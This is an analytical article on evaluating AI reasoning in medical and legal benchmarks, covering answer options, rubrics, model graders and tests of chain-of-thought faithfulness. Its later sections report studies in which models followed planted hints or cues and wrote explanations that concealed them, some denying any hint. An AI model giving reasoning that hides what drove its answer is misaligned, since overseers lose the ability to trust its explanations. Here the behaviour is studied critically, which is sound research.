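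For each correct drug, a language model wrote a reasoning path leading to it, and the wrong options come from these paths. In one case, a scan suggested pneumonia, which called for an antibiotic, and the patient's penicillin allergy and kidney failure then led to levofloxacin at an adjusted dose. If the allergy is ignored, the same path leads to amoxicillin-clavulanate, which is a good wrong option because it contains a penicillin. A model that picks it has probably overlooked the allergy, and the tester can infer this without grading an explanation.

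This format solves the problem of several acceptable drugs only if every wrong option is clearly wrong. A physician reviewed 95 wrong options and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable. Each question has five wrong options, so at that rate about 15% of questions would contain at least one debatable option, though a rate based on three cases is very uncertain. Choosing one debatable option is enough to fail an exact match, and the best model, GPT-5, matched the whole prescription in only 48.7% of questions. The reference chains are less reliable than the options because a second language model, not a doctor, checked them. Each chain gives a plausible reason for the prescription, but it may not be the prescriber's actual reason.

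### Several valid paths in law

Law students often learn to set out an answer as issue, rule, application and conclusion. In the lease question, the issue is whether the landlord can end the lease, the rule is the 30-day limit, the application compares Anna Reed's 35 days with that limit, and the conclusion is yes. This scheme gives the argument a standard order, but it doesn't determine which rule the lawyer should rely on.

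An answer can be correct for more than one reason. Suppose Anna Reed has also sublet the flat without permission, and the lease allows the landlord to end it for that reason alone. Either reason supports a "yes", but a grader whose reference solution mentions only the late rent would reject an answer based on the subletting. The second reason also affects the choice of test. Changing 35 days to 20 no longer changes the correct answer, because the landlord can still rely on the subletting.

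Judges can also agree on an outcome for different reasons, and in some courts they publish separate opinions. Suppose two judges decide that the landlord can't end Anna's lease. The first holds that his notice was defective, and the second that he gave up the right to insist on prompt payment by accepting late rent twice last year. If a tester corrects the notice, the landlord wins under the first judge's reasoning but still loses under the second's. Experts who agree on the original answer may therefore disagree about a variant, so they should record their reasons as well as their answers.

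### Translating statutes into logic

One way to fix a reference derivation is to translate the law into formal logic and let a program work out what follows. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, did this for Chinese criminal law with a system called L4L (L4M in an earlier version). For each article of the code, they write a condition for the article to apply. Each clause then adds a narrower condition and a range of penalties:

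article condition AND clause condition → offence, with that clause's penalty range

As in LexGuard, language models present the case for the prosecution and the defence. Another model turns both accounts into logical statements. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all hold at once, then checks which articles apply. If the statements conflict, the solver finds a minimal conflicting set, and the models revise it, up to three times.

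In the worked example, a man with earlier drug convictions sold 2 grams of methamphetamine and six tablets. The solver tries the clauses on drug trafficking from the most to the least severe. The quantity is too small for the two most severe clauses, and the next requires serious circumstances, which are absent. The last clause applies, with a maximum of three years in prison. L4L proposed two years and a fine of 10,000 yuan, while the court had imposed 14 months and a fine of 11,000 yuan.

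Both sentences are consistent with the derivation, which determines the statutory range but not the sentence within it. OpenAI's o4-mini shows the same gap on a larger scale. About 94% of its outputs were logically consistent and within the statutory range, but its prison terms differed from the courts' by more than two years on average.

Chen and colleagues write that the translation leaves out case law, open-textured standards and deliberately ambiguous provisions. The result also depends on the facts the language models extract. When the researchers changed facts in short cases, L4L found 56.3% of the articles affected by the change, barely more than the 55.9% that DeepSeek V3 found without a solver. In the later LexGuard system, Chen and colleagues also formalised judicial interpretations of the statutes, which fills part of the gap.

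Translating even an exact rule into formal logic requires extra assumptions. For "more than 30 days late", someone has to decide which day counts as the first and what happens if the rent falls due on a public holiday. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of formal legal reasoning, found that language models added assumptions without stating them and gave plausible answers without running the solver on the formal logic. A formal derivation is a good reference for the rule as translated, but a lawyer still has to approve the translation.

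### Ways of scoring a path

Most medical and legal questions have no formal derivation, so the tester has to choose another way to score the explanation.

| Method | What earns credit | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Steps that match one model answer | Simple and repeatable | Rejects other valid routes |
| Required and forbidden steps | Using the essential facts and avoiding listed errors | Leaves the order and method open | Misses errors that nobody listed |
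| Expert rubric | Meeting criteria or descriptions of good reasoning | Can cover matters of judgement | Experts may disagree |
| Model grader | Whatever the tester tells the model to look for | Fast and cheap | May repeat the tested model's mistakes |

A model grader can apply any of the other three methods, so a tester has to check both the standard and the grader.

For the patient with pneumonia, the required steps might be accounting for the penicillin allergy and adjusting the dose for kidney failure. Naming the likely bacterium could be optional, and recommending amoxicillin-clavulanate could be forbidden. An answer could then pass whether it recommends levofloxacin or another suitable antibiotic.

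Jiang and colleagues recommend a division of this kind, with weights set in advance and a cap on the total score when an answer misses a safety-critical item. Without the cap, an answer that covers nine of ten equally weighted items scores 90% even if the missing item is the allergy. They also advise scoring completeness and correctness separately, since an answer can mention most of what experts want and still contain serious errors.

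### MedThink-Bench and model graders

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, measured how much a reference solution helps a model grader. Their benchmark, MedThink-Bench, has 500 complex questions from public medical datasets. Two physicians annotated the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o mini then took each expert step in turn and judged whether the tested model's explanation supported it:

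score = expert steps that the explanation supports / all expert steps

For comparison, GPT-4o mini also graded the explanations without the expert steps, so it had to determine how many steps the question needed. Medical experts graded the same explanations from 12 models.

| | With expert steps | Without expert steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with experts' scores | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.01 to 0.27 |
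| Agreement with experts' ranking of the models (Kendall's τ) | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| Lowest and highest model score (experts: 0.45 and 0.76) | 0.48 and 0.77 | 0.82 and 0.91 |

The grader ordered about four of the 66 pairs of models differently from the experts when it had the expert steps, and about 31 when it didn't, which is close to what a random ranking would give. Without the steps, GPT-4o mini's grading was also far too generous.

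High correlation doesn't guarantee agreement, because a grader that added 0.2 to every score would still correlate perfectly. Experts rejected about 15% of the individual steps the grader accepted, and the grader missed about 16% of the steps the experts accepted.

It is also unclear how much the experts' scores depended on the list of necessary steps. Zhou and colleagues say in one place that the experts decided for themselves which steps were necessary, and in another that they looked for the steps already on the list. If the experts used the list, the correlation shows that a model can check an explanation against it, but not that the list covers every sound reasoning path. The grader accepts steps in any order, but Zhou and colleagues count it as a strength that good graders reject explanations that deviate from the reference, so a physician who recognised shingles at a glance would lose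 points.

The score deducts nothing for false steps, so a long explanation that mentions many possibilities has an advantage. In one case, the grader credited an idea that the model had considered and then rejected. This may help explain why experts gave MedGemma the highest reasoning score, 0.759, although it answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly, while o3 scored lower on reasoning but answered 69.2% correctly. Zhou and colleagues also point out that a wrong answer can come with partly valid reasoning, and a right one with flawed reasoning. A model that gives brief explanations would also score low, however it reached its answers.

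One advantage of the expert steps over the answer key is that scores based on them appear less affected by contamination. MedGemma showed signs of contamination on 25.2% of the questions, more than any other model tested for contamination. On 200 questions without such signs, its accuracy fell notably but its reasoning score hardly changed.

### Two expert rubrics

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) used five difficult cases written by clinicians. The clinicians also drafted an ideal answer to each case, and these answers became the basis for 184 criteria weighted from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). On average, Claude Opus 4.7 earned 47% of the weighted points, GPT-5.4 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. The table shows the share of criteria that each model met.

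| Weight | Number of criteria | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (trivial) | 10 | 90.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 44 | 45.5% | 34.1% | 27.3% |
| 4 | 21 | 38.1% | 38.1% | 23.8% |
| 5 (critical) | 108 | 41.7% | 32.4% | 32.4% |

Ismail and colleagues conclude that the models invert clinical priorities. But the models did about as badly on criteria with weights of 3 and 4 as on the critical ones, and only 11 criteria have lower weights. All three models met every style criterion, so the real contrast is probably between presentation and medical content.

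The researchers also lowered the scores by keeping only cases on which the three models averaged below 60%. One case accounts for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that no model met. It concerns a woman with severe asthma who is pregnant with twins and has pre-eclampsia, a pregnancy disorder with high blood pressure. Without this case, the share of critical criteria that no model met falls from 51% to 31%.

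The same case shows the risk of deriving criteria from a single ideal answer. One criterion requires stating that labetalol, a blood pressure drug, is only *relatively* contraindicated in asthma, meaning that its benefits may outweigh the risk. All three models missed it because they called the drug contraindicated outright. In support of the criterion, Ismail and colleagues cite a study in which 18.5% of women with both conditions received labetalol by injection while in hospital to give birth. The other 81.5% did not, although some of them may not have needed such a drug. Choosing another drug in severe asthma seems defensible, even if the models should have discussed the balance of risks.

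Model graders applying these criteria agreed with the expert on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. Jiang and colleagues warn that such raw agreement can greatly overstate agreement beyond chance, and Ismail and colleagues don't report kappa, which corrects for chance. Their results imply a rough kappa of about 0.85 to 0.88, since the expert marked 38% of criteria as met and a grader who marked the same share at random would agree 53% of the time. That is high, but it may be inflated, because clinicians reconsidered their label whenever at least two of the three model graders disagreed with it. The study also doesn't measure how often two clinicians would disagree, because each criterion has only one expert label.

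*Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a plan to use one rubric for every case. Agha, Jalil and colleagues published this protocol in September 2026 and expect results in winter 2027. Their rubric, REACT-AI, has 13 parts, including the list of possible diagnoses, the treatment plan and the recognition of uncertainty. Graders will score each part from 1 to 3 by matching the written reasoning to a description of each level. They will assess only what the model writes, not its internal process.

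People and language models will first grade the same 180 answers to five cases. The models will then take over grading for a further 3,600 answers, but only on the parts of the rubric where they agree closely enough with the people. One requirement is a weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement, of at least 0.60. This is demanding because an earlier version of the rubric, used with human trainees, reached only 0.56. No model will grade answers from its own family, because models can give higher scores to answers in their own style.

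Insisting on one agreed path limits which cases can be used. Five clinicians wrote seven cases but dropped two because they couldn't all agree on the ideal answer. The remaining five should be easier to grade, but the results won't show how well the rubric works when competent clinicians disagree.

### When a pattern becomes a shortcut

Experts rely on recognition too, so a model that does the same is not always taking a shortcut. A band of blisters on one side of the body is strong evidence of shingles, and a doctor or model that recognises it without listing alternatives has not made a mistake.

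Relying on a pattern is a shortcut when the pattern fails in cases the system is meant to handle. Inferring chlamydia from unprotected sex may be right for most patients at a clinic, but a diagnostic system also has to handle patients with syphilis. Choosing the longest option might work throughout an exam, but it would be useless for diagnosing a patient because there is no list of options to choose from.

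Some errors in the medical tests fit this description. In RxEval, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose labetalol for high blood pressure although the cause was alcohol withdrawal, and GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Chen and colleagues corrected 85.4% of errors like GPT-5.4's by repeating the list of allergies at the end of the prompt, so the models usually had the knowledge but overlooked the allergy. In one of Ismail and colleagues' cases, all three models kept the original diagnosis of heart failure and ignored a fall in a blood marker of fluid overload from 1,240 to 680. mARC-QA builds conflicts of this kind into its questions on purpose.

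Every diagnostic pattern has exceptions, including those that doctors use, so the tester has to state which cases the system is meant to handle. Suppose a pattern gives the right diagnosis for all typical patients and the wrong one for the 5% who are exceptions. A system that relies on it alone scores 95% on a random sample of patients, but only 50% on a test that pairs each typical case with an exception. A doctor who recognises typical cases and notices when something doesn't fit can do well on both. The paired test scores recognition and elimination the same way, because the score depends only on whether the answer changes when it should.

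## Testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer

A model that chooses "chlamydia" because of the words "unprotected sex" can still write sound medical reasoning for that answer, because its training text contains many such explanations. Although the reasoning comes before the answer, the words "unprotected sex" may have determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, in which information flows from the question through the chain of reasoning to the answer, from unfaithful reasoning, in which it flows directly from the question to the answer. The text looks the same either way, so a tester has to change something and observe the effect to tell them apart.

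### Early tests with cues and cuts

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues prompted models with worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The models gave that answer but explained it with other reasons and never mentioned the examples.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the chain of thought of a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They cut the chain off after each sentence and asked for an answer immediately, inserted a mistake and let the model continue, reworded the chain, or replaced it with dots.

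In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is that 7.2% of the population own at least four. When a mistake inserted into the written reasoning changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Its answer clearly depended on the reasoning, but this dependence varied widely across the benchmarks. Including written reasoning changed more than 60% of answers to algebra problems but fewer than 10% of answers to easy science questions. Rewording the reasoning hardly affected accuracy, and replacing it with dots gave no improvement over having none.

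On seven of the eight benchmarks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after writing a chain of thought more often than the larger model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on the chain when it can already answer confidently. Consistent with this, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to solve the task, and that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer.

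### One clinical case, four combinations

A tester can change the question and see whether both the reasoning and the answer change, or edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match.

In a constructed case, an otherwise healthy woman of 40 has mild pneumonia and no allergies. The options are amoxicillin, levofloxacin and two drugs that don't treat pneumonia, and the model correctly chooses amoxicillin. The tester then replaces "no allergies" with "a severe penicillin allergy". Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the correct answer becomes levofloxacin.

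| Reasoning after the change | Answer after the change | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out penicillins | Levofloxacin | The model used the allergy, but the reasoning and the answer may have changed independently |
| Rules out penicillins | Amoxicillin | The answer did not come from the written reasoning |
| Unchanged | Levofloxacin | The allergy affected the answer by a route that the explanation leaves out |
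| Unchanged | Amoxicillin | The model overlooked the allergy, which doesn't show whether the reasoning produced the answer |

The last combination is easy to misread. If the model writes "she can take penicillins, so amoxicillin is suitable" and answers amoxicillin, the reasoning may well have produced the answer, although both are now wrong. If the change preserves the correct answer, as adding an allergy to cats would, the same combination is not an error.

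When the reasoning and the answer both change, editing the reasoning can provide further evidence. The tester restores the original question and inserts "she is severely allergic to penicillin" into the reasoning. If the answer becomes levofloxacin, the reasoning can influence the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have relied on the question because the question contradicts the inserted statement.

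### The August 2026 audit

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* used both methods to test 14 models on 200 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. Nine of the models were ordinary open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, four of them trained for medicine. Two were open 8-billion-parameter models trained to reason at length, and three were closed: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models gave about 364,000 responses in total.

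The researchers wrote 17 edits to the chain and 13 to the question, in several versions of each type below. They call an edit destructive if faithful reasoning should react to it and preserving if it leaves the clinical content intact.

| | Destructive | Preserving |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Cut it short; delete a step; change a number; swap two steps | Add a neutral sentence; replace words with synonyms; swap the phrases around "and" |
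| Question | Remove a sentence; change age or sex; negate a finding; reverse severity | Add an irrelevant fact; change a time phrase |

Some labels are doubtful. Changing "two weeks" to "two years" is labeled as preserving, though it can turn an acute illness into a chronic one. The program that changes numbers can alter the 2 in "Step 2", which has no clinical meaning. The rule for ages changes any adult age up to 60 to 5, 12, 75 or 85, so the 27-year-old man who had unprotected sex could become a child of 5. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions, and one judged 5.6% medically invalid while the other judged 26.9% invalid.

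The main measure is the chain-decoupling rate, the share of edits after which the chain doesn't mention the new detail and the answer stays the same. The researchers calculated it for the 11 open models, using changes to age, sex, negation and severity, for a total of 10,615 cases.

| | Same answer | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain does not mention it | **72.9%** | 16.6% |

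The rate ranged from 25.6% for Meditron-7B to 95.9% for BioMistral-7B, and was 50.9% for the reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These rates come from a simple word search for mentions of the edit in each chain. The search often flagged mentions that weren't there, but using a language model to check for mentions by meaning gave almost the same overall rate, 74.3%.

These results are good evidence that the models' written reasoning often doesn't reflect a changed detail. They are weaker evidence that the reasoning had no part in the answer, because in 72.9% of cases neither the reasoning nor the answer changed, which is the ambiguous combination from the pneumonia case. In the audit's example, when "acute mountain sickness" is changed to "chronic mountain sickness", Llama-3.1-8B still writes about the acute form and chooses acetazolamide, which its reasoning supports. The 16.6% of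 cases in which only the answer changed are clearer evidence that something missing from the written reasoning influenced the answer.

Judging by the clinicians' figure of 98.5%, keeping the original answer was often not a mistake, but that figure includes questions they found ambiguous. Both clinicians said the edit definitely left the answer the same for 60.4% of the questions, and they never agreed that it had changed.

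The audit's other two tests are meant to close this gap. In one, the researchers edited the chain and measured accuracy, which changed by at most 1.7 points in 12 of the 14 models. They conclude that the chain doesn't produce the answer, but their record of individual answers complicates that conclusion. The table covers the seven open models with complete results, and its accuracy column is an average over five types of edit.

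| Model | Change in accuracy after chain edits | Answers changed by cutting the chain | Answers changed by a neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +1.7 points | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 20% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | 26% | 16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.7 | 11% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −1.2 | 17% | 1% |
| Med42-8B | +0.6 | 23% | 5% |
| Meditron-7B | −3.2 | 53% | 40% |

Many of these changes did not show up in accuracy because gains offset losses, as in the tests with meaningless filler. Cutting the chain changed answers more often than adding a neutral sentence did, by 8 to 18 percentage points, so the rest of the chain seems to matter for some answers.

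An unchanged answer after a cut is also hard to interpret, because the audit let the model continue writing and it could restore the missing steps. Lanham's team avoided this by asking for the answer immediately. *MamaReason* (2026), a study of clinical models, also distinguishes between asking a model to answer from a partial chain of reasoning and checking whether that partial chain already states a diagnosis. If it does, an unchanged answer is expected.

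The remaining test compared the nine ordinary open models' answers with and without a chain. The median difference in accuracy was only 0.4 points, so most of these models didn't need a chain for such questions. But Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.1 points lower with a chain, so asking for one must have changed at least 12% of its answers. This is hard to reconcile with the written reasoning having no effect on the answer.

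The audit's secondary measures add little about faithfulness. Models changed their answers almost as often after preserving edits as after destructive ones, but this comparison means little when most destructive edits leave the answer defensible. On MedQA, changing age or sex moved accuracy by 1 to 7 points. The clinicians also reviewed 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were harmful. An automatic hazard score based on words such as "sepsis" and "stroke" flagged only two of the 75.

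For the closed models, the researchers saved only the answers after each edit, so they couldn't calculate the decoupling rate.

### Closed models and their explanations

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, March 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. Each model gave up to five reasons and supported each with a quotation from the question. The researchers then masked one quotation at a time in the question and asked the model again.

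| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with one clue masked | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 90% | 5% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 78% | 11% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 84% | 9% | 22% |

Masking a clue changed the answer in only 10 to 12% of cases. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removing clues helped more often than it harmed, which they take as a sign of unfaithful explanations. However, their comparison uses percentages of very different totals. GPT-5 lost 5% of 92 correct answers (about 4.6) and corrected 31% of 8 wrong ones (about 2.5). Masking therefore did more harm than good, which the lower accuracy of all three models confirms. (The paper's text gives Claude's drop as one point, but the table gives eight, which fits its loss and correction rates.) The study also did not rerun the unchanged questions as a control,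 so some of the changes may be ordinary variation.

Another test checked whether the models would favor one answer position after seeing three worked examples in which the correct option was always B. They wrongly chose B in only 1 to 2% of questions, and no explanation mentioned the pattern. Gemini may have avoided B, since its accuracy was 80% when B was correct and 97% when it wasn't.

Hints had a much larger effect. When the prompt ended with a hint that named a wrong option as correct, GPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude's explanation mentioned the hint in 51 of 100 cases, and the other two models' explanations never did. Claude followed the hint equally often whether or not its explanation mentioned it. The program used to detect these mentions searched mainly for the word "hint", so it could have missed subtler ones. Even so, the result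 shows that a strong model of 2025 could give a medical explanation for an answer it had taken from the hint. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hint while using one.

Afolabi's team also asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate the models' replies to 30 questions from a medical forum on a scale from 1 to 5. The physicians' scores for medical accuracy were 4.03 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. For potential harm, where lower is better, GPT-5 scored 1.69, Claude 2.03 and Gemini 2.04. Scores for logical consistency hardly differed, ranging from 4.02 to 4.10. The laypeople trusted all three models about equally, with scores from 3.83 to 3.98.

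These ratings can't validate the other tests, because they concern different questions and measure the quality of a reply rather than how the model reached it.

### Objections to the tests

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still be true in what it does say. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text must omit some influences, so the explanation may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In their tests of three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought that led to a hinted answer did not mention the hint. Yet replacing such chains with three dots changed up to 60% of the answers, depending on the model and hint, and up to 72% with larger models, including Qwen3-32B.

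Dots are unusual text, however, and a model may change its answer because it has rarely seen a question followed by them. The audit's neutral sentences have the same problem, since they include a remark about the order of operations in the middle of a medical explanation. Zaman and Srivastava offer a better method, which swaps chains that the model wrote itself. They take one chain written without the hint and another written with it, then measure the probability P of the hinted answer:

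direct effect = P(hint, original chain) − P(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new chain) − P(no hint, original chain)

Suppose P is 10% with neither the hint nor the new chain, 30% with only the hint and 50% with only the new chain. The direct effect is then 20 points, and the indirect effect, through the chain, is 40. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every benchmark, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. But a chain whose last sentence names the hinted option could raise P whatever its reasoning, so a tester should remove that sentence before the swap.

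Swapping chains doesn't work as well when a fact in the question has changed. If the chain mentions a penicillin allergy and the question says there is none, a good model should follow the question. Tests that insert an error into the chain have the same problem. A model that writes "this patient has no allergies" and returns to amoxicillin has corrected the error, and its answer may still come from its reasoning. The tester should therefore read the continuation and count corrected errors separately from ignored ones.

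When several clues support an answer, masking one of them may not change it. One of Afolabi's questions describes a baby with repeated bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and white blood cells full of microbes. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. Masking "recurrent bacterial infections" removes little information, because the next sentence mentions the infections again and the other findings still point to the syndrome. The tester can mask every mention of a clue, then all the cited clues together. If the model still chooses the syndrome, its answer didn't depend on the evidence it cited.
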